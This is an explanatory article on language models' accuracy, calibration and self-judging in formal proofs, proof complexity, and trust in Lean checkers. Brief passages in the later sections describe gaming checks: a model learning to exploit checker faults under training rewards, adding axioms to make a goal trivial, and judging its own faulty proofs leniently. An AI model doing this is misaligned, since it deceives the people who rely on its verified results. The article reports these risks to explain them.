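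### Does a model know when it is unsure?

A model that misses its own errors might still have less confidence in the proofs that contain them. Arkoudas and Batzoglou measured confidence only on equational proofs, which turn one expression into another by replacing parts with equal ones, so the results may not carry over to Boolean proofs. In each of 200 such equational proofs, every model either filled a gap or declared it impossible to fill, then rated its confidence from 1 to 5. The researchers converted these ratings into probabilities of 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% and compared them with how often the answers were right. For example, if a model is right on 70% of the answers it rates 5, the error at that level is 25 percentage points.

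GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had an average error of 12 points, and Claude Opus 4.5 had 13. Every other model's error was above 20 points, mostly from overconfidence, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's was above 40. Some of this error could come from converting the models' ratings to percentages, since a model's "4" need not mean 75%. But no reasonable conversion would explain DeepSeek V3's error, because it wrongly declared about 150 gaps impossible to fill and its median confidence in those answers was 4.

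The more accurate model isn't always better calibrated. Gemini 3 Pro solved 62% of the problems and Claude Opus 4.5 only 41%, yet Gemini's average confidence error was twice as large. When GPT-5.2 gave its top confidence rating, its accuracy was within one percentage point of 95%, so a user could reasonably rely on those answers and check the rest. For at least one lower rating, however, its confidence was off by 50 points.

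### Can a model be the judge?

The best models judge short formal proofs fairly well. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the right verdict on 97% of the proofs in PL1-PC and accepted none of the 53 faulty proofs in PL3-PC. But a judge that misses 5% of errors would still have about a 7% chance of rejecting all 53, and planted errors may be easier to spot than errors in a proof that a model has tried to make convincing. None of the four models tested is good enough at judging proofs of 700 lines or more.

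It is less clear whether models judge their own proofs more leniently. In PL1-PC, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly judged 91% of its own proofs and 89% of o3's. o3 correctly judged 81% of its own and 92% of Gemini's, and it accepted faulty proofs at a rate 33 percentage points higher when they were its own. Arkoudas and Batzoglou find no compelling evidence of bias, because the samples are small and the difference falls just short of statistical significance, but it is large enough to justify a bigger test.

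*QED* (2026) describes a system for research-level mathematics whose developers first used the same model to write and check proofs in separate calls. The model often missed subtle flaws in its own work, so they switched to a more independent checker. They report this as experience from development, without error rates, but it suggests that starting a fresh conversation is not enough to make a model an independent judge.

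Training can make models better at checking solutions. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that even small models became much better at judging their own solutions, and those of another model, after they were trained to verify solutions. Training them only to solve problems helped little and sometimes did harm. In *Can Language Models Learn to Reject Their Own Bad Reasoning Steps?* (2026), researchers trained a small add-on that lets a model discard its own bad steps as it writes. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose by 5.4 to 10.1 points, but the models wrote 21% to 40% more text.

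Even with a good judge, most accepted proofs can be wrong if valid proofs are rare. Suppose a model attempts a hard problem 100 times and only one proof is valid. A judge that accepts every valid proof and 5% of the invalid ones will accept about six proofs, five of them wrong. Using the judge to guide the search for a proof can make this worse, because the search favours whatever the judge wrongly rates highly. Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*, warn of this effect and try to reduce it by keeping several lines of reasoning alive and adding some randomness to the choice of steps. A symbolic checker is safer for Boolean proofs written in a formal language.

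## Do complexity theory and model architecture explain the failures?

Xia and colleagues' larger model fell from 98% at depth 7 to 32% at depth 13. In April 2025 they wrote that such a drop "should be expected of any reasoning method given the co-NP hardness" of Boolean reasoning, so they don't take it as a sign that the model can't reason. If they are right, low scores on deep proofs mostly reflect the difficulty of logic and are weak evidence about language models. But co-NP-hardness concerns how fast difficulty grows with size for the hardest problems, and most of their test problems are not hard in that sense.

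### What co-NP-completeness means

Complexity theory sorts problems by how the work of solving them grows with the size of the input. The class P contains the yes/no problems that a program can solve in polynomial time, at most nᵏ steps for an input of size n and a fixed k. NP contains the problems where every "yes" has a certificate that a program can check in polynomial time. Satisfiability is in NP because a satisfying assignment is such a certificate. In co-NP, every "no" has such a certificate. Entailment is in co-NP because a "no" can be justified by one row of the truth table where the premises are true and the conclusion is false.

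Entailment is also co-NP-complete, so a program can quickly translate any other problem in co-NP into a question about entailment. A polynomial-time method for entailment would therefore solve every problem in co-NP and NP in polynomial time. Nobody has found such a method or proved that none exists, and doing either would settle whether P equals NP.

Xia and colleagues prove that entailment remains co-NP-complete when implication is the only connective, even though every such formula is satisfiable, since it is true when all its atoms are. Their proof translates clauses into implications, using a new atom x to stand for "false". For example, ¬p becomes p→x, and p∨q becomes (p→x)→q. The original clauses contradict each other exactly when their translations entail x. For p∨q, ¬p and ¬q, the translations are (p→x)→q, p→x and q→x, and two uses of modus ponens derive x.

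A co-NP-complete problem can have easy instances, and even whole families of them. For example, it is easy to prove that p₁ implies p₃₀ by following a long chain of implications.

### Must some proofs be long?

A proof can be hard to find because there are many candidates to search, or because even the shortest proof is very long. In 1979 Stephen Cook and Robert Reckhow connected the length of proofs with complexity classes. Their very broad definition of a proof system, which *Algebraic Proof Complexity* (2016) sets out, requires that all tautologies and only tautologies have proofs, and that a program can check a proof in time polynomial in its length.

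Cook and Reckhow proved that some system of this kind has polynomial-length proofs of all tautologies exactly when NP equals co-NP. If such a system exists, its proofs are short certificates that a formula is a tautology. This puts the co-NP-complete problem of recognizing tautologies, and therefore all of co-NP, in NP. Conversely, if NP equals co-NP, every tautology has a short certificate, which can serve as its proof. Most complexity theorists expect the two classes to differ, in which case every proof system needs longer than polynomial-length proofs for some tautologies.

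Researchers have proved that some weaker proof systems, including resolution, need exponentially long proofs for certain formulas. Each line of a resolution proof is a clause, and the only rule derives C∨D from C∨x and D∨¬x. In 1985 Armin Haken proved this lower bound for the pigeonhole principle, the principle that n+1 pigeons can't each have their own hole if there are only n holes. In 1987 Alasdair Urquhart proved the same for Tseitin formulas on suitable graphs. ProofGrid also uses Tseitin formulas, which encode parity problems.

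Raz's *P ≠ NP, Propositional Proof Complexity, and Resolution Lower Bounds* describes a bound that holds for any number of pigeons. With n holes, a resolution proof has a length of at least roughly 2 to the power of the cube root of n. For 1,000 holes, that is only 2¹⁰, or 1,024, ignoring the constant factor. An exponential lower bound therefore may not rule out short proofs for some quite large problems.

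Haken's and Urquhart's bounds don't apply to natural deduction or complete Hilbert systems. Each line of a resolution proof must be a disjunction of atoms and negated atoms, whereas a line of a Hilbert proof can be any formula, including one that counts how many atoms are true. Samuel Buss used such formulas in 1987 to give polynomial-length proofs of the pigeonhole principle in Frege systems, the complexity theorists' name for complete, textbook-style Hilbert systems. *Superpolynomial Length Lower Bounds for Tree-Like Semantic Proof Systems* (2026) also includes Tseitin formulas among the simple benchmarks that strong systems can refute efficiently.

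*Proof Complexity of Linear Logics* (Akbar Tabatabai and Jalali, 2026) states that Frege systems and natural deduction are polynomially equivalent, so translating a proof from one to the other need only lengthen it polynomially. The deduction-theorem recipe can exceed this bound because it roughly triples the proof each time it removes an assumption. Better translations avoid the repeated tripling by attaching all the current assumptions to each line as one condition.

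No one has proved a super-polynomial lower bound on proof length for NDL or the Hilbert system with A3, so no family of tautologies is known to require very long proofs in either system. *Exponential Gaps Between Intuitionistic Linear Extended Frege Systems*, from September 2026, still calls proving such a bound a major open problem. The other new bounds of 2026 apply to restricted systems. One covers Frege proofs that use each line at most once and limit the size of the lines. Another, in *Random (log n)-CNF Formulas Are Hard for Depth-2 Frege with Modular Gates* (2026), covers proofs whose formulas have only two layers of connectives, some of which can count remainders.

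The resolution bounds matter for how a model searches. A prover that picks a value for an atom, follows the consequences and backtracks after a contradiction is in effect building a resolution proof. On a hard family of Tseitin formulas, it will need exponentially many steps however well it picks values, while a prover that tracks parity won't. DeepSeek R1 used this kind of backtracking on SAT puzzles. It is unclear whether ProofGrid's Tseitin problems are large enough for the exponential growth to explain the strong models' failures on them.

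### A hypothesis that fell in October 2026

Until recently, a hardness argument could also appeal to the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999. They conjectured that for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps on some formulas with n atoms. In October 2026 OpenAI refuted this. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), its algorithm takes a time that grows as a polynomial multiplied by

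2^(O(n log log n / √log n)).

The exponent grows slightly more slowly than n, so for large enough n the algorithm beats any bound of the form 2^(cn). Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents another refutation, discovered by an internal Claude model and formalized in Lean. Both algorithms also count the satisfying assignments.

These results don't affect a model's difficulties with formulas of 10 or 20 atoms. If we take logarithms to base 2 and ignore the constant, the fraction log log n / √log n equals 1 at n = 65,536, so up to about that size the bound is no improvement on trying all 2ⁿ assignments. The constants raise that size much further. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store. Computational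 Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) predicts that no version will ever beat the method that practical SAT solvers use.

The refutation also does not affect co-NP-completeness, and whether P equals NP is still open. But it weakens one form of the hardness argument, because we can no longer assume that the worst cases of 3-SAT take fully exponential time.

### Two axioms give a different logic

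Xia and colleagues' complexity result doesn't match their models' task. They prove that entailment is co-NP-complete, but the models have to find a proof from A1, A2 and modus ponens. Some entailments have no such proof, because the two schemas give only the implicational part of intuitionistic logic.

To show that A1 and A2 can't prove Peirce's law, ((p→q)→p)→p, we can use three truth values, 0, ½ and 1. Let A→B have the value 1 if A's value is at most B's, and otherwise let it have the same value as B. Every instance of A1 and A2 then has the value 1. If A and A→B both have the value 1, so does B, which means that modus ponens never leads from formulas with the value 1 to one with a lower value. Now set p to ½ and q to 0:

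| Formula | Value |
|---|---|
| p→q | 0 |
| (p→q)→p | 1 |
| ((p→q)→p)→p | ½ |

Peirce's law has the value ½, so no proof from A1 and A2 can end in it.

Richard Statman proved in 1979 that deciding whether a formula has a proof in this logic is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE contains the problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes all of NP and co-NP and is probably larger, so Xia and colleagues' task is probably harder in the worst case than they claim.

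*Proof complexity of intuitionistic implicational formulas* (Jeřábek, 2015) shows that the exponential lower bounds on proof length for intuitionistic logic also hold for formulas that contain only implication. *A simplified lower bound for implicational logic* (2023) gives a shorter proof that works directly in natural deduction. Some theorems of the two-schema system therefore have only extremely long proofs. But these theorems are carefully constructed from facts about large graphs, and a generator of random implications is very unlikely to produce one.

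### How hard are the problems in the test?

The two solved problems that Xia and colleagues print contain only four atoms, P, Q, R and S. Checking the entailment takes a truth table with 16 rows, whatever the depth. Writing a proof is a different task, but when all the leaves of the generator's tree are premises, a very simple program can do it:

1. Start with the premises.
2. Whenever the collection contains both X and X→Y, add Y.
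3. Stop when the goal appears.

Each formula that the program adds is the right-hand end of some premise. The collection can't grow beyond the number of premises plus the number of arrows in them, so the program finishes in polynomial time. It always reaches the goal, because the generator's own proof uses only these steps. It also doesn't need to select only the useful steps, because an unnecessary line doesn't invalidate a proof.

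Both printed examples fit this description. In the depth-7 example, whose premises are X, Y and X→(Y→G), the program adds Y→G and then the goal G. The depth-4 example takes a single step.

The formulas don't grow very quickly either. Each time the generator adds a use of modus ponens, it replaces a leaf h with f and f→h, so the premises grow by two copies of f. The premises contain 28 occurrences of atoms at depth 4 and 55 at depth 7. If the random formulas stay about the same size, the premises should contain around 90 or 100 at depth 13.

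A problem built from its solution can still be hard. For example, it is hard to recover two large primes from their product, even though multiplying them is easy. Xia and colleagues' problems are easy because the premises show which formula to prove next. The exception is the rare problem with an axiom among its leaves, where the program might get stuck because it never introduces instances of A1 or A2.

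Co-NP-hardness therefore doesn't explain the drop between depths 7 and 13. A conventional program would solve the depth-13 problems as reliably as the depth-7 ones and take only slightly longer. The drop shows that the larger Llama model hasn't learned to do reliably what this program does.

### What a network can compute in one pass

The limit may come from the models' architecture. The language models in these tests are transformers, neural networks that process text through a fixed number of layers. Each layer processes all positions in the text in parallel, and each position can use information from others. The last layer gives a probability for each possible next token.

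A single pass therefore allows only a limited number of successive steps. For example, the BERT model with hand-set weights could only solve problems up to a depth roughly equal to its number of layers.

William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that a transformer with limited numerical precision can compute in one pass only what fixed-depth circuits with gates that count can compute. Most complexity theorists believe that such circuits can't solve every problem in P. If they are right, no such transformer can do forward chaining of unlimited depth in one pass, and a model that must answer "yes" or "no" immediately will fail on sufficiently deep problems, however long it trains.

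Writing out intermediate steps removes this limit, because the model can read what it has written and build on it. *Can Transformers Reason Logically?* (Pan, Ganesh and colleagues, 2024) summarises the main results, which show that a transformer can decide every problem in P if it writes a polynomial number of tokens, and can simulate any computer program if there is no limit on the number.

A Hilbert proof is a series of intermediate steps. Once a model has written Y→G, it can use that line in the next step without deriving it again. So the one-pass limit gives no reason to expect failure on Xia and colleagues' problems. Xia and colleagues also list "no backtracking ability" among the weaknesses of language models. A model can't delete a token it has written, but it can write that an attempt has failed and start another.

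### A transformer that solves SAT

Pan and colleagues show that a transformer can solve SAT by writing down guesses and going back when they fail. Take the clauses ¬p∨q, ¬p∨¬q and p∨r, which have only two atoms each to keep the example short:

1. The model guesses that p is true.
2. It derives q from ¬p∨q.
3. The clause ¬p∨¬q is now false, so the model writes a symbol for going back.
4. It sets p to false and derives r from p∨r.
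5. Every clause is true, so it answers "satisfiable".

Pan and colleagues' network looks for consequences across the whole formula in a single pass, because it processes all the clauses at once. For formulas with up to p atoms, it has seven layers and about p² parameters, and it never generates more than p × 2^(p+1) tokens, or about 42 million for 20 atoms. On most formulas the researchers tried, it generated at most 8p × 2^(0.08p) tokens, or about 485 for 20 atoms. They built the network and confirmed that it solved random formulas perfectly.

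However, the construction needs different weights for each maximum formula size, so it does not provide one network that solves formulas of every size. A transformer never concentrates its attention entirely on the right place, and the resulting small errors eventually spoil the calculation on larger formulas.

Pan and colleagues then trained ordinary transformers on written examples of the same procedure. The models did well on unfamiliar kinds of formulas if they had seen the number of atoms in training, but poorly on other numbers of atoms. Proving that suitable weights exist doesn't show that training will find them, and a model can learn a procedure that works only at familiar sizes.

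Wang and colleagues conclude that weaknesses in long reasoning aren't fundamental to the architecture, since the training their models needed grew only as a power of the depth. This shows no barrier at the depths they tested, though there could be one at greater depths. They also cite earlier work which found that training only on correct solutions, one token at a time, fails to teach transformers long chains of reasoning. Xia and colleagues trained their Llama models this way, so the training method is a more likely cause of the failures than the architecture.

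### Do small errors add up?

The larger Llama model wrote far fewer correct depth-13 proofs than a constant error rate per line predicts. A constant error rate is a popular explanation for failures on long problems. If a model gets each step right with probability q and the errors are independent, it completes a proof of L steps with probability q^L.

Lines get longer as proofs get deeper, so counting symbols is fairer than counting lines. Suppose each formula the generator picks contains ten atoms and the longest premise contains all the others, as in the printed depth-7 example. In Xia and colleagues' format, a depth-7 proof then has about 110 atom occurrences and a depth-13 proof has about 290. A success rate of 98% at depth 7 means roughly one error in 5,400 atoms. At the same error rate, 95% of depth-13 proofs would be correct. A success rate of 32% at depth 13 implies about one error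 in 250 atoms.

Chance can't account for such a large difference. Even if the model's true success rate at depth 7 were 90%, the same calculation would predict 76% at depth 13. The model must be getting less reliable at each symbol as the problem grows. It may lose its place in long formulas, for example, or pick the wrong premise.

The explanation works better for some stronger models. In ProofGrid, the circuit proofs are about ten times as long as the basic ones. If writing a circuit proof were like writing ten basic proofs in a row, a model that solves a share s of the basic problems would solve a share s¹⁰ of the circuit problems. The table compares this prediction with the actual scores after repairs.

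| Model | Basic problems | Circuits, predicted | Circuits, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 90% | 94% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98% | 82% | 87% |
| GPT-5.1 | 97% | 74% | 82% |
| GPT-5 | 92% | 43% | 41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 54% | 36% |
| o3 | 80% | 11% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99% | 90% | 14% |

For the first four models, the prediction is within eight points, which is surprisingly good for a crude formula. Circuit problems mainly test whether a model can carry out a plan, and we should expect errors to add up as it does so. The formula fails badly for o3 and Claude Opus 4.5, so it can't be a complete explanation.

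Errors also accumulate more slowly if a model catches and corrects them. At an error rate of 1% per line, correcting nine errors out of ten would raise the share of flawless hundred-line proofs from 37% to 90%. This is one reason a long chain of working before the final proof can help so much.

If a model makes errors at a constant rate per step, its accuracy falls by the same proportion with each added step, so the largest drops in percentage points come first. Wang and colleagues note that other benchmarks also show S-shaped declines, where accuracy holds up for a while and then falls steeply. An S-shape suggests that a model's method stops working beyond a certain problem size.

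### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

*The Illusion of Thinking*, a June 2025 paper by researchers at Apple, set off a public argument about such a decline. The researchers gave reasoning models puzzles of increasing size, including the Towers of Hanoi, and found that accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain point. Near that point the models also began to write out less reasoning, although they had room for more. Putting the solution procedure in the prompt hardly helped. The researchers saw this as evidence of a basic limit on how these models reason.

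Critics attributed the failures to the test. In a reply titled *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Alex Lawsen pointed out that the largest puzzles required move lists longer than the models' output limits, and that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution. Lawsen also reported that models did well when asked to write a program that prints the moves.

The objection about the impossible puzzles is correct. The output limit is a weaker defence, because models were failing on towers of around ten discs, whose 1,023-move solution would have fitted within the limit. But performance can collapse suddenly without a basic limit on the models' abilities, because each extra disc doubles the number of moves. A model that gets 99.9% of moves right would solve 77% of towers with eight discs, 36% with ten and only 2% with twelve. This calculation doesn't explain why the models wrote less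 working as the puzzles got harder.

In ProofGrid, too, a tight token limit may explain Claude Opus 4.5's low score on circuits, but o3 gave up on one circuit problem because it greatly overestimated how long the proof had to be.

### Unfamiliar notation, or too many choices?

Unfamiliar notation explains many of the slips in NDL, but it does not explain the much lower scores in the Hilbert system well. A1, A2 and modus ponens appear in many logic textbooks, so if familiarity were decisive, models would do better in the Hilbert system.

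The need to search is a better explanation there. A model often has to invent an axiom instance that appears nowhere in the problem before it can use modus ponens. Restricting the search to pieces of the premises and goal would make it manageable, but can make proofs much longer. Akbar Tabatabai and Jalali prove that some goals have short proofs if a proof may establish and then use any kind of intermediate formula, but only exponentially long ones if it may not. This result also concerns very large problems, though, so we can infer little from it about the short ones in ProofGrid.

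A simple experiment could measure how much of the difficulty comes from search. Researchers could take Hilbert problems with known proofs and add the required axiom instances to the premises, along with a few unneeded ones. The model would then only have to apply modus ponens. If GPT-5.2's strict score rose from 26% to about the 84% it achieves in NDL, finding the instances would be the main obstacle. If the score barely changed, the model would be struggling with the long formulas themselves.

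## What does a proof checker let us trust, and what does it leave unchecked?

The ProofGrid models wrote their proofs without help, but someone who needs a proof can run a checker on a model's output, discard any proof that fails and ask again. This works even if the model is quite unreliable, because a wrong proof only wastes time. The checker has to be reliable, but it is a much smaller program than the model.

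### How far do repeated attempts go?

If each attempt at a proof succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. GPT-5.2 wrote strictly correct proofs for 26% of the Hilbert problems in PL4-PW. If it had a 26% chance on each problem, ten attempts would raise its success rate to 95%. A model with a 1% chance would need about 460 attempts to reach 99%. At such low rates, repeated attempts are useful only with a proof checker, because a model acting as judge would accept too many wrong proofs.

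But GPT-5.2 would also score 26% if it always solved the same quarter of the problems and never solved the others, in which case further attempts would add nothing. Real provers fall somewhere in between. *Hilbert* (Varambally, Voice and colleagues, 2025) gives results for several provers on the 244 test problems of MiniF2F, a collection of mathematics problems often used with Lean.

| System | Attempts or model calls per problem | Problems solved |
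|---|---|---|
| STP | 3,200 | 65.0% |
| STP | 25,600 | 67.6% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-32B | 4 | 74.6% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-32B | 8,192 | 92.2% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-32B, correcting its own proofs | 1,024 | 92.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16,384 | 49.1% |
| Delta Prover, using Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16,384 | 95.9% |
| Hilbert, using Gemini 2.5 Pro and Goedel-Prover-V2-32B | at most about 11,300 | 99.2% |

STP solved 65.0% of the problems with 3,200 attempts per problem and 67.6% with 25,600. If all the problems had been equally hard for STP, the second figure would have been above 99.9%, so STP had almost no chance of solving most of the remaining problems, however often it tried.

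### What does feedback add?

A checker can also identify where a proof went wrong. When Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote whole proofs from scratch, it solved only about half of the problems. Delta Prover uses the same model but splits problems into parts and uses Lean's error messages to repair faulty proofs. It solved almost all of the problems.

Splitting a proof helps because the checker can accept each part separately. Suppose a proof needs ten lemmas and a model gets each one right half the time. It will get all ten right in one attempt only once in 1,024 times on average. If it keeps each lemma that passes and retries only the others, it needs about 20 lemma attempts in total.

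Varambally and colleagues' system, Hilbert, takes this further (despite its name, it has nothing to do with Hilbert systems):

1. A model trained to write Lean proofs tries the theorem four times.
2. If all four attempts fail, a general-purpose model looks up related theorems, writes an informal proof and turns it into a Lean outline. Each intermediate claim ends in "sorry", Lean's mark for a missing proof.
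3. Lean checks that the outline would prove the theorem if the claims were true.
4. The models try to prove each claim. If one looks false, they revise the outline, and if one is still too hard, they split it again in the same way, up to five levels deep.

Hilbert failed on two of the 244 problems. It solved 70.0% of PutnamBench, a set of 660 problems from a university competition. It solved only 13.3% with a weaker general-purpose model in place of Gemini 2.5 Pro, so feedback from a checker doesn't make up for a model that can't find a good outline.

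### Machine-checked proofs in late 2026

Vals AI's *ProofBench* (2026) tests models on Lean proofs in advanced undergraduate and graduate mathematics. A model has up to 40 turns to search Lean's mathematical library, Mathlib, and run Lean code before it submits a proof. By 29 October 2026, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and the specialised system AlephProver had each solved all 100 problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest model on ProofGrid's harder writing tasks, solved 26.

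AlephProver solved 99 problems when Vals AI limited it to $75 per problem, but it failed on the last one. Three more runs at the same limit failed in the same way. With a $500 limit, it solved the problem at a cost of $113.

DeepSeek V4 scored only 16% on ProofBench because it usually used up its turns without submitting a proof. Nearly every proof it did submit was correct. When a model can check its work before submitting it, it tends to fail by submitting no proof rather than a wrong one, and a missing proof is much less dangerous.

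AI systems have also produced machine-checked proofs of famous open problems. In September 2026 OpenAI published results on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, with complete Lean versions. According to Computational Complexity (2026), the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who was working on the same subject, held back one of his results because its Lean check had not finished. In October OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) calls one of the biggest problems in its field. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) reports that this proof also has a Lean version. The refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis followed later that month.

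On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude. Maier (2026) points out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the release consisted of Lean code and a four-page note, without a paper. The code has 17 million lines, so a person reading one line every five seconds would need about twelve working years to read it all.

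The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified a Lean proof of the hypothesis after confirming that the statement in Mathlib correctly expresses the hypothesis, the code compiles, the theorem it proves is exactly that statement, and several independent checkers accept the proof. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records that all 175,187 files compiled without errors and that one independent checker, nanoda, checked the full proof in about 28 minutes.

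### Why were the Boolean scores so low?

Differences between the models partly explain why AI can prove the Riemann Hypothesis when GPT-5.2 failed on three quarters of some short Boolean problems. ProofGrid's newest models date from early 2026, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's ProofBench score shows how quickly Lean results have improved since then.

The conditions also differ. A ProofGrid model had one attempt, and a single misnamed rule made its proof fail under strict checking. Even at one error per million lines, the chance of writing 17 million correct lines in one attempt would be about one in 24 million. With a checker, a model can find and fix its errors file by file.

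Lean also lets models skip the steps that made the Hilbert problems hard. It has tactics that pass a whole Boolean problem to a SAT solver, so a model rarely has to pick an instance of A1. Models' training data also includes a great deal of Lean code but practically no NDL.

Finally, ProofGrid counts every failure, while proving a famous theorem takes only one success. We can't tell from the new proofs how many other problems the same systems tried and failed to solve. Low unaided scores are therefore a poor guide to what a model can prove with a checker, but they still matter when people rely on reasoning that hasn't been run through one.

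### Could a model use a solver instead?

For Boolean problems, a model could call a SAT solver instead of writing a proof. *MathConstraint* (2026) measures how much such tools help on 329 combinatorial problems. It reports that when models could run Python code and solvers, accuracy rose from 18.5% to 70.5% for Claude 4.6 Sonnet, from 51.7% to 72.9% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 66.9% to 80.9% for GPT-5.5. Claude, the least accurate without tools, gained the most because the solver did the searching that Claude had done badly.

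Arkoudas and Batzoglou, who gave models no tools, call it "infeasible" for a model to build even a proof checker during a task. Janota and Olšák (2026) give some reason to doubt this claim. In *LLM2SMT*, they had Claude Code, a programming agent running the Sonnet 4.6 model, build an SMT solver without any human-written code. An SMT solver extends a SAT solver to atoms with their own meaning, in this case equations, so it can recognise, for example, that a=b, b=c and a≠c contradict each other.

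The finished solver handled 7,468 standard test problems within the time limit, compared with 7,500 for z3, a leading solver that experts have developed over many years. The agent also found a shortcut for a family of problems that contain a chain of conditions such as "either x₁=y and y=x₂, or x₁=z and z=x₂". A solver that tries every combination must check 2ⁿ cases for n such conditions. But x₁=x₂ follows from either alternative, through the same argument by cases that models write in NDL. The agent's program adds that equation at the start and solves the problems instantly.

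However, the agent needed a lot of guidance. Its first version ignored Boolean connectives. It wrote its own rudimentary SAT solver and used an existing one only when the researchers insisted. They also had to point out missing features repeatedly. Writing proofs was the hardest part. The researchers wanted a Lean proof for each unsatisfiable problem, but only 285 of about 4,170 passed. Many of the others hit Lean's time or memory limits, and the researchers found no erroneous proofs.

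This project shows that a model can build a serious reasoning tool, but not that it can do so unaided in the middle of a task. ProofGrid's basic problems would require a much simpler program, though, so Arkoudas and Batzoglou's claim is probably too strong for current models that can run code. Giving such a model the ProofGrid prompt and letting it write programs would test this.

### Does the formula mean what we intended?

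A solver or checker works on formulas, so someone has to translate the original question into them. Take the rule "the door opens only if the alarm is off". If o means the door opens and a means the alarm is on, the correct formula is o→¬a. A careless translator might write ¬a→o, which means the door opens whenever the alarm is off. From ¬a→o and ¬a, modus ponens gives o. A checker will accept this proof, but the original rule doesn't imply that the door opens when the alarm is off.

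The same problem arises in Lean, where definitions can hide it. In *MENTA v6*, González (2025) announced a full formalisation of a statement equivalent to the Riemann Hypothesis, with no missing proofs. A reader soon pointed to a comment in the code that labelled the zeta function, which the hypothesis is about, as a stub. If a definition is only a placeholder, a theorem about it proves nothing about the real function. Rute (2025) warned that notation can mislead in the same way, because code can change what a familiar symbol means. Alpöge's proof avoided these problems by using a statement that experts had already vetted.

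Translating a theorem into Lean can be harder for models than proving it. *FormalTCS* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on theorems from 143 recent papers in theoretical computer science. The best model, Claude Opus 5, translated 11.2% of them correctly. Given correct Lean statements, it proved 28.7% within eight attempts. The 11.2% may be too low, because a translation counted as correct only if an automatic search could prove it equivalent to the reference version, and such a search can miss an equivalence.

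### Premises and axioms

A proof shows that the goal follows from the premises, but a checker doesn't test whether the premises are true. Suppose the premises are "the backup is complete" and "if the backup is complete, it is safe to delete the originals". The proof that deletion is safe takes one step, and it is valid even if the backup failed.

Contradictory premises are worse, because any statement can be proved from them. Janota and Olšák's program deliberately writes the conditions of an unsatisfiable problem into a Lean file as axioms, then derives "False" from them to show that the conditions conflict. Lean accepts the proof, but it would also accept a proof of 1=2 added to the same file. A SAT solver can find such a contradiction in Boolean premises, but no program can do the same for every set of axioms in mathematics.

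A model can also make a hard problem easy by adding an axiom. If it has to derive q from p, it can add p→q and finish in one step. Lean has a command that lists the axioms a theorem depends on, so anyone who runs it can easily catch an added axiom. Sutherland found that the Riemann proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms.

People may still disagree about which proof methods to allow. One Lean tactic, native_decide, proves a claim by running compiled code, so the proof depends on Lean's compiler as well as its kernel, the small program that checks proofs. Vals AI at first rejected such proofs, then accepted them because its instructions had not forbidden them, a change that affected seven models.

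### What if the checker is wrong?

The kernel can have bugs too. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that if we repeatedly halve even numbers and replace each odd number n with 3n+1, we always reach 1. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* recounts that both Lean and nanoda accepted the disproof even though it was wrong.

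According to Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), the kernel didn't properly check certain complicated definitions, which made it possible to prove anything. Nanoda didn't have this bug, but it had a different one, and Kumar's proof exploited both. Lean's developers say they released a fix one hour after receiving a report of the bug, in an account quoted in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. Days earlier, they had fixed another kernel bug, which Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) credits to Patrick Hulin and GPT-5.6 Sol.

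Independent checkers are a good defence against accidental errors. If two checkers each wrongly accept one bad proof in a thousand and their faults are unrelated, both will accept only one in a million. This calculation fails when someone looks for a bad proof that will pass both, as Kumar did. Training could have a similar effect if it rewards a model for every proof that a checker accepts, because the model may learn to exploit the checker's faults.

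Some faults lie outside the kernel. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a few lines of nonsense that Lean displayed as a checked proof. The cause was a bug in the function that extracts pieces of text, and the bug affected all stable versions up to 4.33.1. Sutherland compiled the Riemann proof with version 4.33.1, so it was valuable that checkers written separately in other languages also accepted the proof.

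These bugs don't make Lean untrustworthy. Kumar's false proof took deliberate effort, and the fix came quickly. But some Lean users expect flaws that are harder to catch. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* announces a bet that within a year, an AI-written proof of an apparently important result will be found to be flawed only after at least 48 hours of expert attention. The bet covers both bugs in Lean and subtly wrong statements.

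### Reasoning that never reaches the checker

People usually want to check an argument written in ordinary language, and a model can translate it into a formal one. *LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) studied how well this works with 23 students in a linear algebra course. The students wrote proofs in their own words, and the system translated each step into Lean, tried to prove it and translated the result back into English.

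Experts then compared the Lean versions with what the students had written and found that LeanSide had changed the meaning of 19% of the incorrect steps (22 of 117) but only 2% of the correct ones (18 of 1,038).

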